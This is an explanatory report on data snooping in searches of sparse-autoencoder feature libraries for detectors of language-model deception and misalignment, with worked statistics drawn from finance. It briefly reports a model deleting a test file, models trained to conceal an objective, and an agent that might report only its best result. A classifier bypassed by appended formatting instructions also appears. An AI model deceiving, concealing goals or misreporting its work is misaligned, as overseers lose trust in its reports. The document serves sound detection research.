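# Data snooping when searching feature libraries for misbehaviour detectors

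## Feature libraries, misbehaviour detectors and stock-market anomalies

Data snooping means using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it, without correcting for that choice. It is an old problem in statistics that has recently appeared in AI safety. Researchers who want to catch a language model deceiving its users or cheating on its tasks can search tens of thousands of measurements of the model's internal activity for the one that best separates misbehaviour from normal conduct. In any set of examples, some of those measurements will separate the two by chance, and choosing the highest scorer favours them.

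Financial economists have had the same problem with the stock market. Over several decades, they reported hundreds of company characteristics that seemed to predict which shares would earn higher returns, then disagreed about how many of these predictions were real. Their corrections and the debate over them provide a long record of what happens to findings from this kind of search.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces a library

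A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its layers it represents every token as a long list of numbers, the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few active features from a much larger set. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of such networks from Google DeepMind, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activations x into feature strengths f, and a decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

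f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The matrices W and vectors b hold numbers that the network learns, and σ is a function that sets negative or small values to zero. Each column of W_dec is a fixed direction in the space of activations. That direction is the feature, and f_i is the strength of feature i on the token in question. (Lieberum and colleagues call the direction a "latent" and keep "feature" for the concept that the model supposedly represents. The two need not coincide.)

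Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on activity:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

S may be the sum of the strengths (an L1 penalty) or the number of nonzero features (L0), and λ sets how much accuracy is traded for sparsity. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the K strongest features. Without a penalty or a limit, the network could spread each token over thousands of features. The objective has no term for deception or any other concept. A person or another language model labels each feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active.

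Feature libraries vary widely in size. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) compares libraries of roughly 4,000 to 64,000 features on small models. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses 65,536 features, with a budget of 128 active features, for a layer of Qwen3.5-9B that has 4,096 activations. The Gemma Scope libraries range from 16,384 features to about a million, with intermediate sizes including 32,768 and 65,536. The main Gemma Scope release contains more than 30 million features, many of them probably near-copies.

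A bigger library is more likely to contain the feature a safety team needs. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic describes an episode in which the model deleted a test file. A feature for self-aware rule-breaking was active at the time, but the researchers found no feature for awareness of being graded, although another tool suggested such awareness. They suspected that their library was too small to include one. However, each feature added to a library is another candidate that can score highest in a search by chance.

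### Picking a detector

A detector is a rule that uses a model's internal activations to compute a score and raise an alarm for a stated kind of misbehaviour. The simplest way to get one from a feature library is as follows.

1. Collect transcripts and label each as misbehaving or normal.
2. Run the model on them and record the strength of every feature on every token.
3. Pool each feature over the tokens of a transcript, usually by taking the maximum or the mean, so that every transcript has one number per feature.
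4. Rank the features by how well that number separates the two groups, and keep the winner.
5. Set a threshold above which the detector raises an alarm.

Suppose a feature's pooled scores are 9, 8, 6 and 3 on four misbehaving transcripts, and 5, 4, 2 and 1 on four normal ones. With a threshold of 5.5, the detector catches three of the four misbehaving transcripts, a true positive rate of 75%, and flags no normal ones, a false positive rate of 0%. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 catches all four misbehaving transcripts but also flags two of the normal ones.

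AUROC is the area under the curve that plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen misbehaving transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Here the misbehaving transcript scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this good if the feature had no connection with the labels. There are 70 ways to assign four "misbehaving" labels among eight transcripts, and 4 of them give an AUROC of 0.875 or more, so p = 4/70, or about 0.06. This p-value is correct for a feature chosen before anyone looked at the scores, but it is far too small for the best feature found by searching through thousands.

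The t-statistic addresses the same question by comparing averages. It is the difference between the two group means (6.5 − 3 = 3.5) divided by the standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce (about 1.6). Here it is about 2.2. In large samples, a t-statistic of 2 or −2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold for a single test.

Published searches follow the recipe with variations. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, searched for reasoning features rather than misbehaviour features. They took each feature's maximum activation over the tokens and ranked the library by Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. They kept the top 100, and ranking by AUROC gave consistent results. Yu and Olson (2026), in *VFUSE*, used mean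 activations to search 12,288 features of a protein-design model for signs of hazardous proteins. Their best single feature reached an AUROC of 0.819. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) picks deception-sensitive features from a library of 128,000 by the largest change in average activation between truthful and deceptive prompts.

The largest of these searches compares models instead of transcripts. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied versions of GPT-4o that behaved maliciously on unrelated questions after OpenAI researchers trained them on bad advice. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average activation rose after the training and took 1,000 as candidates. They tested these by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations and observing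 what the model does, and ended with ten. One of the ten, which they named "toxic persona", perfectly separates the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

That result is weaker evidence of detection than it sounds, because the models compared overlap with the nine whose activations produced the ranking. However, Wang and colleagues report that a single misaligned model is enough to bring the most relevant features to the top. Steering, unlike a ranking, can show that adding a feature produces misbehaviour, but that feature need not be active whenever misbehaviour occurs. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, starts from the other end of the ranking, with the 1,000 features whose activation fell most.

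*White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the Mythos system card, describes an automated pipeline that flags training transcripts when feature activations reach the 99th percentile. If a team sets this cut-off for one feature on a million transcripts, it will have about 10,000 to read, regardless of how many transcripts contain misbehaviour.

### The same search in the stock market

An anomaly, or factor, is a company characteristic reported to predict which stocks earn higher returns. One example is the ratio of book value to market price. To test an anomaly, a researcher sorts all stocks by the characteristic at regular intervals, buys those at one end of the ranking and sells short those at the other. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price falls. The short sales fund the purchases, so this long-short portfolio needs no initial investment.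 Its return in each period is the return on the stocks bought minus the return on the stocks sold.

As with pooling, researchers must choose how to construct the portfolios. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, sort stocks into thirds, while an earlier study whose conclusions they dispute sorted them into tenths. The two studies also weight large companies differently and hold the portfolios for different lengths of time.

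The usual summary of performance is the Sharpe ratio, the portfolio's average excess return divided by its volatility, which is the standard deviation of those returns. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, spell out its link to the t-statistic. The t-statistic for an average return over T periods is the mean divided by (standard deviation / √T), and therefore

t = Sharpe ratio × √T

In their worked example, a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over twenty years of monthly data, which gives a t-statistic of 0.75 × √20, or about 3.4, and a p-value of 0.0008. Over five years, the same ratio would give a t-statistic of only 1.7, below the usual significance threshold of about 2.

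Cohen's d has the same build as the Sharpe ratio: an average difference divided by a spread. With n transcripts in each group, t = d × √(n/2). In both fields, then, a large enough sample makes a feeble effect highly significant, and for detectors this matters more than one might expect. Take *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a one-author post on the forum LessWrong. It reports a search of 65,536 features in a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had deliberately trained to hide an objective. The data were 3,573 pairs of responses, one concealing the objective and one admitting it. The post divides the customary 0.05 by the number of features, which sets the bar at a p-value of 7.6 × 10⁻⁷, and counts 43 features that pass. (One of the five it lists as passing, number 4028, misses the bar with 4.5 × 10⁻⁶.)

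The post gives no AUROC, so the rough estimates here are this report's own, based on the formula. With 3,573 responses on each side, a feature passes that strict threshold once its t-statistic reaches about 4.95, which requires a d of only 0.12. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, the AUROC would be about 0.53. Under the same assumption, the strongest feature the post lists, with a p-value of 5 × 10⁻³⁰, has an AUROC of about 0.58. Real feature scores do not follow bell curves, so these figures are approximate, but they suggest that the features may well differ on average between concealment and confession and yet each be close to useless as a detector on its own.

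Harvey and Liu cite a count of at least 316 factors that finance researchers had tested as explanations of stock returns. They argue that a single-test p-value might make sense for someone who starts from an economic theory and tests its implications, but not for someone who tries hundreds of strategies and presents the most profitable. By 2011 the economist John Cochrane was complaining of a "factor zoo", and in 2016 Harvey, Liu and Heqing Zhu concluded that most claimed findings in the field were probably false. Jensen and colleagues disagree, arguing that most factors do replicate.

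### What corresponds to what

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, raises the same worry about feature libraries. He argues that anyone who examines thousands of features will find many that correlate with any target by chance alone. He compares the problem to ones in genomics and neuroscience. The analogy with finance in the table is this report's own and does not come from Enkhbayar or from Harvey and Liu.

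| Role in the search | Stock market | Feature library |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Company characteristic | Feature |
| Contrast | Stocks bought against stocks sold short | Misbehaving against normal transcripts |
| Unit of evidence | One month's return | One labelled transcript |
| Strength of the effect | Sharpe ratio | Cohen's d or AUROC |
| Data for discovery | Backtest on past returns | Labelled evaluation set |
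| Real use | Live trading | Deployment |

The analogy is weakest on the outcome, because stock returns are recorded, while somebody has to decide which transcripts show misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues defined misalignment as malicious intent to harm or control humans, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. They had GPT-4o grade answers to 44 prompts against a rubric, and checked a sample of the high-scoring answers by hand. Merely expressing a desire for more power did not count as misalignment. Another team might reasonably count it, and could then get a different ranking from the same activations. An AUROC for a misbehaviour detector measures agreement with a labelling procedure, and that procedure can introduce artefacts that the detector learns. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts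 about biological weapons, using machine-written examples. One influential feature responded to instructions about academic formatting, which were more common in the harmless examples. When the researchers added such instructions to the end of harmful prompts, the classifiers judged almost all of them harmless.

Detector builders have an advantage over economists because they can often get more transcripts on demand. Economists must wait for new months of data or use data from other countries, as Jensen and colleagues did with 93 countries. Ma and colleagues used a language model to write texts that contained no reasoning but would still activate a supposed reasoning feature, which is a much harder test than another batch of the original data. But generated data may share the quirks of whatever generated it. Bricken and colleagues found that taking the maximum over tokens worked best on the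 machine-written test sets, while reading only the last token worked better on the one written by people.

A feature library has a stated size, whereas Harvey and Liu warn that economists may have tried thousands of strategies that nobody reported. But that size is only a minimum for the number of candidates searched. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) offers libraries in several widths for three places in every layer of the Gemma 3 models, and a team that looks through a few of them has multiplied its candidates. Trying different pooling rules adds more. In the concealment search, the signal appeared only when the author used the response alone, and vanished when the author pooled over the whole conversation.

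Both formulas for t assume that the observations are independent. Monthly returns are close enough to independent for Harvey and Liu to adopt the assumption, but labelled examples are often related to one another. Yu and Olson's best classifier, a probe trained on all the features together, scored an AUROC of 0.877 when they split the proteins at random between training and testing, and 0.817 when they kept related proteins on the same side of the split. Transcripts written from one template are related in much the same way, so a thousand of them may provide only as much evidence as a few dozen independent ones.

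## How good the best of many useless features looks

If a researcher tries ten useless trading strategies, each with a 5% chance of passing a significance test, the chance that at least one will pass is 40%. Harvey and Liu get this figure from the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the single-test p-value and N is the number of independent tries. In a feature library, N is far larger than ten. In the eight-transcript example above, an AUROC of 0.875 had a p-value of 4/70. Among 65,536 useless features, about 3,700 would score at least that well, and about 940 would separate the two groups perfectly.

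Eight transcripts are too few to trust. With fifty or five thousand, the effect of luck depends on how far a useless feature's AUROC typically deviates from 0.5, and on how much further the best of N such features deviates.

### One useless feature

If a feature has no connection with the labels, every ordering of the transcripts is equally likely and the AUROC averages 0.5. With n₁ misbehaving and n₀ normal transcripts, its standard deviation is

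SD = √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀))

*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2018) uses this formula, with a bell curve centred on 0.5, to describe classifiers with shuffled labels. The formula comes from the Mann-Whitney U test, as *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020) explains. U is the number of winning pairs (14 in the eight-transcript example), and AUROC is that number as a share of all pairs.

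With 20 transcripts in each group, the standard deviation is √(41/4,800), or about 0.092. This is larger than the 0.025 that 400 independent coin tosses would give, because the 400 pairs are not independent. Each transcript takes part in 20 pairs, so one odd transcript shifts 20 comparisons at once.

### The luckiest of 65,536

Now express each feature's score as a number of standard deviations above 0.5. The scores of useless features then behave roughly like draws from a standard normal distribution. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the average value of the largest of N independent draws:

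E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))

Z⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal draw stays below with probability q, γ is about 0.577 (the Euler-Mascheroni constant) and e is about 2.718. On average, one draw in N exceeds the first Z⁻¹ value. The largest draw exceeds it about 63% of the time, sometimes by a wide margin, so the average of the largest draw is somewhat higher than the first value. Including the second, larger Z⁻¹ value in the weighted average accounts for the difference. For N = 65,536, the two values are 4.17 and 4.39, and their weighted average is 4.30.

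Lopez de Prado (2015), in a slide presentation, multiplies this number by the standard deviation of the scores across trials. The same step works for AUROC:

expected best AUROC ≈ 0.5 + E[max] × SD

Both sources are about Sharpe ratios, and the application to features is this report's own. The table gives the results for three library sizes.

| Transcripts in each group | SD of one useless feature | Best of 16,384 | Best of 65,536 | Best of 1,048,576 |
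|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.092 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.573 | 0.579 | 0.589 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.523 | 0.525 | 0.528 |

With 50 transcripts in each group, the best feature in a library of useless ones will typically have a measured AUROC of 0.75. A genuine feature with a true AUROC of 0.70 would usually score lower, so the search would return the wrong feature and an inflated score. With 500 transcripts in each group, the genuine feature would easily score highest.

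The best useless feature's score depends only weakly on the size of the library, because E[max] is always below √(2 ln N), which grows very slowly. With 50 transcripts per group, a library 64 times larger raises that score by about 0.05, while ten times as many transcripts cut its excess over chance by more than two thirds.

Bailey and colleagues turn their formula round to find the shortest backtest that keeps luck below a given level. With five years of data, 45 independent strategies are enough to produce an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1 when none has any merit. With two years, seven are enough. For detectors with equal groups, the corresponding number of transcripts per group is roughly

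n ≈ E[max]² / (6 × (A − 0.5)²)

where A is the highest AUROC that one is willing to see from luck. For 65,536 features, holding A to 0.60 takes about 310 transcripts in each group, and holding it to 0.55 takes about 1,230. The formula can also vindicate a result. Luck alone would lift the best of Yu and Olson's 12,288 protein-model features to the 0.819 they reported only if their data amounted to about 25 independent proteins of each kind.

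A score that is high only by luck does not last in new data. Bailey and colleagues simulated random walks with no trend and repeatedly picked the one with the best Sharpe ratio over the first half of the period. The selected walks had an average Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 in that half and about zero in the second.

### Fewer independent tests than features

The table's figures are approximate, and most of the corrections lower them. The formula uses a normal approximation, which is inaccurate for extreme scores in small samples. With ten transcripts in each group, it predicts a best AUROC of 1.07, although the maximum possible is 1. With 20 in each group, it predicts 0.90, but counting the possible orderings gives a figure closer to 0.87. With 50 or more, the error is below 0.01.

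Some features cannot reach a high AUROC by chance. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, counts a feature as "dead" if it never activates on the evaluation data. Such a feature gives every transcript a score of zero, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. A rarely active feature also stays close to 0.5, because AUROC counts a pair in which both transcripts score zero as half a win. If a feature is active on only five of 100 transcripts, and all five are among the 50 misbehaving ones, its AUROC is still only 0.55. In a small sample, the useless features that score highest by chance are therefore ones that are often active. Pooling by the maximum over a long transcript makes more features active somewhere in it, so more of them can score highly by chance.

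Features also overlap. If two features are nearly copies, they succeed or fail together and count as little more than one test. An example from Bailey and colleagues shows how strong this effect can be. They generated about four years of random daily prices and tried 8,800 trading rules, which differed in the day of entry, the holding period, the stop-loss and the direction of the bet. The best rule had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a single-test calculation put the chance that its true ratio was below zero at less than 1%. But 8,800 independent rules would have produced an expected best of about 1.9. A ratio of 1.27 is what one would expect from roughly 100. (This comparison is a rough one, since it rests on a single random price series.)

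The reduction may not be as large for a feature library. Even if only a tenth of 65,536 features were effectively independent, the best useless AUROC with 50 transcripts per group would fall only from 0.75 to 0.72. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials by principal component analysis, which finds the separate directions in which a set of scores varies. This could underestimate the number of trials here, because with 100 transcripts the method can find at most 99 components, however large the library. Ninety-nine independent tests would imply a best AUROC of only about 0.65, but thousands of features that combine those components in different ways can still produce a much higher one by chance.

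### A thousand transcripts from twenty scenarios

With 5,000 transcripts in each group, as in the bottom row of the table, chance can make a useless feature look only slightly useful, provided the transcripts are independent. This formula and those for t all assume independence. But a team that needs thousands of examples will often have a language model write many variations on a few scenarios, and those transcripts are not independent.

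Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics to test prompts written this way. The design effect is

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Dividing the number of prompts by DEFF gives the effective sample size. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, DEFF is 3.4, and the prompts carry as much information as 29% of their number would if they were independent.

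Suppose a team writes 20 scenarios with misbehaviour and 20 without, and generates 50 transcripts from each scenario. It then has 1,000 transcripts in each group and searches 65,536 features.

| Correlation within a scenario (ρ) | Effective transcripts per group | Expected best useless AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 169 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.90 |

Kaur describes putting an effective sample size into formulas meant for independent data as a first-order heuristic, and the same caution applies here. The value of ρ also differs between features. A feature for hospital vocabulary is active in all 50 versions of a hospital scenario, so its ρ is close to 1, while a feature for commas may have a ρ near 0. Features with a high ρ stray furthest from 0.5 by luck, and the search picks whichever feature has strayed furthest, so the library's average ρ is too optimistic.

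Writing a misbehaving and a normal version of every scenario helps a lot, because the vocabulary of a hospital scenario, for example, then appears in both versions and cancels out. The contrast between the two versions still varies from scenario to scenario, and only more scenarios can average that variation out.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much such grouping increases the standard error on real language-model tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 3.05 times as large once Miller allowed for questions that share a passage. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 9, so the test is about as precise as one with roughly 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. These are errors in average scores, not in AUROCs, but they show that the size of the increase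 has to be estimated from the data, which is difficult with very few groups. In the simulations with grouped questions in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model with the groups built in gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

The LessWrong search for concealment features used 3,573 pairs of responses, and the strongest feature reported in the post reached an estimated 0.58. If the pairs are independent, the best of 65,536 useless features should reach about 0.53, so 0.58 is clearly more than luck would produce. If the pairs carry only as much information as 500 independent ones, luck would be enough to produce 0.58.

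Adaptive testing further reduces the number of trials. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A hundred transcripts that an automated attacker collects in one continuous session should also count as one trial.

### The part of the search that nobody counts

Besides the layers, library widths and pooling rules already mentioned, a team can vary the library's random seed, the prompts that produced the transcripts and the threshold, which affects any reported detection rate but not AUROC. Each choice adds candidates only if the team makes it after seeing which option scores best. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection in Gemma-2-27B, took its sparse autoencoder features from a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, because of limited computing power. The study may have missed a better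 layer, but it also avoided choosing a layer that scored best by chance.

Suppose a team tries four layers, three pooling rules and five sets of prompts, and reports the best result. It has searched up to 3.9 million candidates instead of 65,536. With 50 transcripts in each group, the expected best AUROC among useless features rises from 0.75 to at most 0.80. This modest increase might suggest that undisclosed choices hardly matter.

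In *Forking paths in financial economics*, Coqueret (2024) ran every combination of a set of reasonable research choices, calling each combination a path. He first tested whether economic indicators predict the overall stock market return. The analysis had ten stages, including the frequency of the data, the treatment of missing values and outliers, the choice among six predictors, the start and end dates, and the estimation method. The options at these stages combined to give 27,648 paths, each producing a t-statistic.

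Coqueret then held some choices fixed, let the others vary, and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest t-statistics. The average gap was 0.78 with one free choice, 1.66 with two, 5.3 with five and 15.7 with nine. Each further choice widened the gap by about 30% or more. If the t-statistics were independent draws of pure noise, the gap with nine free choices would be about 8 at most, so luck cannot account for the whole spread. Changing the predictor or the period changes the question being tested, and sometimes the true answer changes too. Changing the prompts or the pooling rule in a detector search may do the same, in which case the formula for useless features understates how far a flexible team can move its result.

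Coqueret's second study is closer to a library search. It built portfolios from each of 82 company characteristics in 576 ways, for 47,232 paths in all. Published papers usually defend a result with robustness checks that change one setting at a time. The 14 paths that changed a single default choice, as these checks do, gave an average gap of 4.1 between the highest and lowest t-statistics, less than half the 9.1 for the full set.

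Coqueret also asked how high a t-statistic the best of the 82 must reach to be significant at the 5% level. Resampling the returns of the default portfolios gave a hurdle of 4.5. Using the alternative paths instead gave 8.2 or 12.7, depending on the benchmark. The best characteristic in the default design had a t-statistic of 6.74, which clears only the first hurdle. The higher hurdles are probably too strict as a test of whether an effect exists, since they treat real differences between periods as noise. Coqueret accepts that they would reject many genuine effects and says the method does not suit purely inferential purposes. Still, about half a dozen characteristics kept positive average returns however he built the portfolios.

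Other people's attempts are harder to count than a team's own. Bailey and colleagues describe a fraud in which a manager emails a market forecast to many investors, telling half that prices will rise and half that they will fall. Each month the manager drops those who received the wrong forecast. After ten months, one recipient in 1,024 has seen ten correct predictions in a row and doesn't know about the other 1,023. Honest research can produce the same effect if twenty teams look for a deception feature and only the one that finds something publishes. An AI agent told to find a good detector may also try hundreds of configurations and report only one, although its logs can preserve the count. Bailey and colleagues argue that nobody can assess the risk that a backtest is overfit without knowing the number of trials. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) uses that number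 in its correction, which belongs with the formal methods in the next section.

### Luck, confounds and changes of population

When a detector looks good in testing but fails in use, any of three errors may be the cause. People often call all three overfitting, but they have different remedies.

| Error | What went wrong | Score on new data from the same source | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
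| Selection luck | The winner happened to suit this sample | Falls | New independent examples |
| Shared confound | Throughout the dataset, the labels go with something other than misbehaviour | Holds up | Examples that break the link |
| Change of population | Transcripts in use differ from those in the test | Holds up | Labelled examples from actual use |

All the calculations so far in this section concern selection luck. More independent transcripts reduce it, and testing on a held-out set reveals it, as long as nobody has already used that set to make choices.

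Neither remedy removes a confound. Chaibub Neto and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise Parkinson's disease from phone-sensor recordings of people walking. The patients were mostly older than the healthy participants, and age also changes how people walk. The classifiers scored an AUROC above 0.81 on test data with the same imbalance. The researchers then shuffled the disease labels only among people of the same sex and similar age, which removed any direct link between walking and disease but kept the link through age and sex. Classifiers retrained on the shuffled labels still averaged an AUROC of about 0.7.

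Chance cannot explain that figure. The test set had 331 patients and 1,255 healthy participants, so the standard deviation of a useless classifier's AUROC is about 0.018, and 0.7 lies 11 standard deviations above 0.5. The researchers estimated that the disease itself accounted for an AUROC of about 0.66. A larger study with the same imbalance would have produced a more precise estimate with the same bias. Bricken and colleagues' classifiers made this kind of error when they relied on an academic-formatting feature. The shuffling method works only for confounds that someone has thought of and recorded.

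A detector that measures the right thing and was tested properly may also fail because the transcripts have changed. Suppose a genuine deception feature occasionally activates by accident on innocent text. If a team scores each transcript by the feature's maximum activation, a longer transcript is more likely to include one of these accidental activations. A detector tested on short conversations could therefore raise many false alarms on long ones.

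Test prompts can differ greatly from real use. Kaur compared two collections of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. Textual similarity averaged 0.18 between prompts within the test collections and 0.057 between test prompts and real queries. However, the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how much the test prompts differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to make that comparison.

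## Discounting the winner's score for the size of the search

With 50 transcripts in each group, the best of 65,536 useless features will typically reach an AUROC of about 0.75. A correction for multiple testing lowers the best score found in a search according to the number of candidates. Finance took these corrections from general statistics, and most of them apply to detectors with little change. They all reduce false finds but also discard some genuine ones.

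### Three corrections on six p-values

Harvey and Liu demonstrate three standard corrections on six trading strategies with p-values of 0.005, 0.009, 0.0128, 0.0135, 0.045 and 0.06. Each of the first five would pass at the usual 5% level if it were the only strategy tested.

Bonferroni's method multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, here six. Only the first strategy passes the 0.05 threshold, with an adjusted p-value of 0.03. The method controls the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false find in the whole search. If each of the six tests has a 0.05/6 chance of a false find, the chance of any false find is at most 0.05, even if the strategies are correlated.

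Holm's method controls the same error rate but is less conservative. It multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five, the next by four and so on, but never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. The second strategy now passes at 5 × 0.009 = 0.045, and the third just fails at 0.0512. Both methods give the best candidate the same adjusted p-value, so Holm's method doesn't help a team that wants a single detector.

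The method of Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli (BHY) controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false finds among all reported finds. Suppose a researcher accepts the four strategies with p-values up to 0.0135. Six useless strategies would produce 6 × 0.0135 = 0.081 such results on average, which is about 2% of four finds. BHY multiplies this share by a safety factor for correlated tests, c(M) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M. For six tests the factor is 2.45, and the result is 0.0496. In general, the adjusted value for the strategy with the i-th smallest p-value is

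p × M × c(M) / i

or the adjusted value of the strategy with the next larger p-value, if that is lower. The first four strategies all end up at 0.0496 and pass together.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | BHY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.0496 |
| 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0128 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0135 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.0496 |
| 0.045 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.132 |
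| 0.06 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.147 |

(Harvey and Liu leave the largest p-value unadjusted under BHY, so they give 0.06 for both of the last two strategies. The standard procedure multiplies it by c(M) like the others. The same four strategies pass either way, but with other p-values the shortcut could let through strategies that should fail.)

Harvey and Liu recommend BHY for finance. They think the family-wise error rate suits a space mission, where one failed part is a catastrophe, whereas an asset manager can tolerate a few false finds among many. A safety team may need to control the false discovery rate when shortlisting features for further study, and the family-wise rate when choosing the one feature it will rely on. With 65,536 features, c(M) is about 11.7, so BHY is more lenient than Bonferroni's method only when at least a dozen features pass together. If only one passes, BHY requires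 a p-value about 12 times smaller than Bonferroni's method does.

### From an adjusted p-value back to a Sharpe ratio

Investors think in Sharpe ratios, so Harvey and Liu convert the adjusted p-value back into a Sharpe ratio, which they call the haircut Sharpe ratio. They start with the strategy described earlier, whose annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years of monthly data gave a single-test p-value of 0.0008.

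1. Adjust the p-value for the number of strategies tried. With 200 independent trials, 1 − (1 − 0.0008)²⁰⁰ is about 0.15.
2. Find the t-statistic that would give a p-value of 0.15 in a single test, which is about 1.44.
3. Divide by √20 to get back to an annual Sharpe ratio, which is 0.32.

The search has cost the strategy nearly 60% of its Sharpe ratio. (Step 1 assumes independent trials. For p-values this small it gives almost the same answer as Bonferroni's method.)

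Fund managers already had a rule of thumb for this problem, which was to halve every backtested Sharpe ratio. Harvey and Liu call that a serious mistake, because the right discount depends on how strong the original result was. They compare two published strategies, assuming 50 trials for each. Buying stocks with high earnings relative to their price has a Sharpe ratio of 0.43, and the discount removes almost half of it. A strategy known as betting against beta has a ratio of 0.78, and the discount removes only 7.9%.

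The difference arises because the tail of the bell curve thins out faster the further out one goes. Multiplying a p-value by 50 lowers the weaker strategy's t-statistic from about 3.0 to 1.5, but lowers the stronger one's only from 7.29 to 6.64. Across all their methods and numbers of trials, Harvey and Liu find that the haircut is almost always above 50% for Sharpe ratios below 0.4 and never above 25% for ratios above 1.0. A flat cut therefore discounts the best strategies too much and marginal ones, which are probably flukes, too little.

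### The haircut for a detector

The same steps work for AUROC, although this calculation is this report's own, not Harvey and Liu's. With 50 transcripts in each group, a useless feature's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.058 around 0.5. A measured AUROC of 0.80 is therefore 5.2 standard deviations above chance, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. If the library has 65,536 features, multiplying the p-value by that number gives 0.015, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64 in a single test.

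The two-sided version is appropriate when the team would also accept a feature that is less active during misbehaviour. Such a feature has an AUROC below 0.5 and becomes a detector when the team reverses its sign, so each feature has two chances to score well by luck.

| Measured AUROC | Standard deviations above 0.5 | Single-test p-value | After Bonferroni | Haircut AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
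| 0.75 | 4.3 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 5.2 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.015 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 6.9 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹² | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.80 |

The fund managers' rule of halving the excess over 0.5 would instead give 0.63, 0.65 and 0.70. That leaves the first feature with a respectable score even though the search gave no evidence for it, and lowers the third feature's score far too much.

A haircut AUROC of 0.64 means that a feature the team had chosen in advance would have needed an AUROC of 0.64 to provide equally strong evidence. It is a measure of significance, not a prediction of how the detector will do on new transcripts, and the true AUROC could well be higher. Similarly, a haircut score of 0.50 means that a search of this size could easily have produced the measured score by luck, not that the feature is useless. With 5,000 transcripts in each group, the haircut would barely reduce a measured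 0.80. Predicting future performance requires shrinkage, the subject of the next section. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) treats estimating the winner's true Sharpe ratio as a separate problem, and points out that the strategy with the best measured ratio may not have the best true one.

An adjusted p-value of 0.015 does not mean that the feature has a 98.5% chance of being genuine. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd) lists this confusion among five common errors in using Sharpe ratios. The chance that a feature is genuine also depends on how many genuine features the library contained, and there may be none.

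### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado build the correction into the test itself. Instead of comparing a strategy's Sharpe ratio with zero, they compare it with SR₀, the ratio that the luckiest of N useless strategies would reach on average:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + ((kurt − 1)/4) × SR²) )

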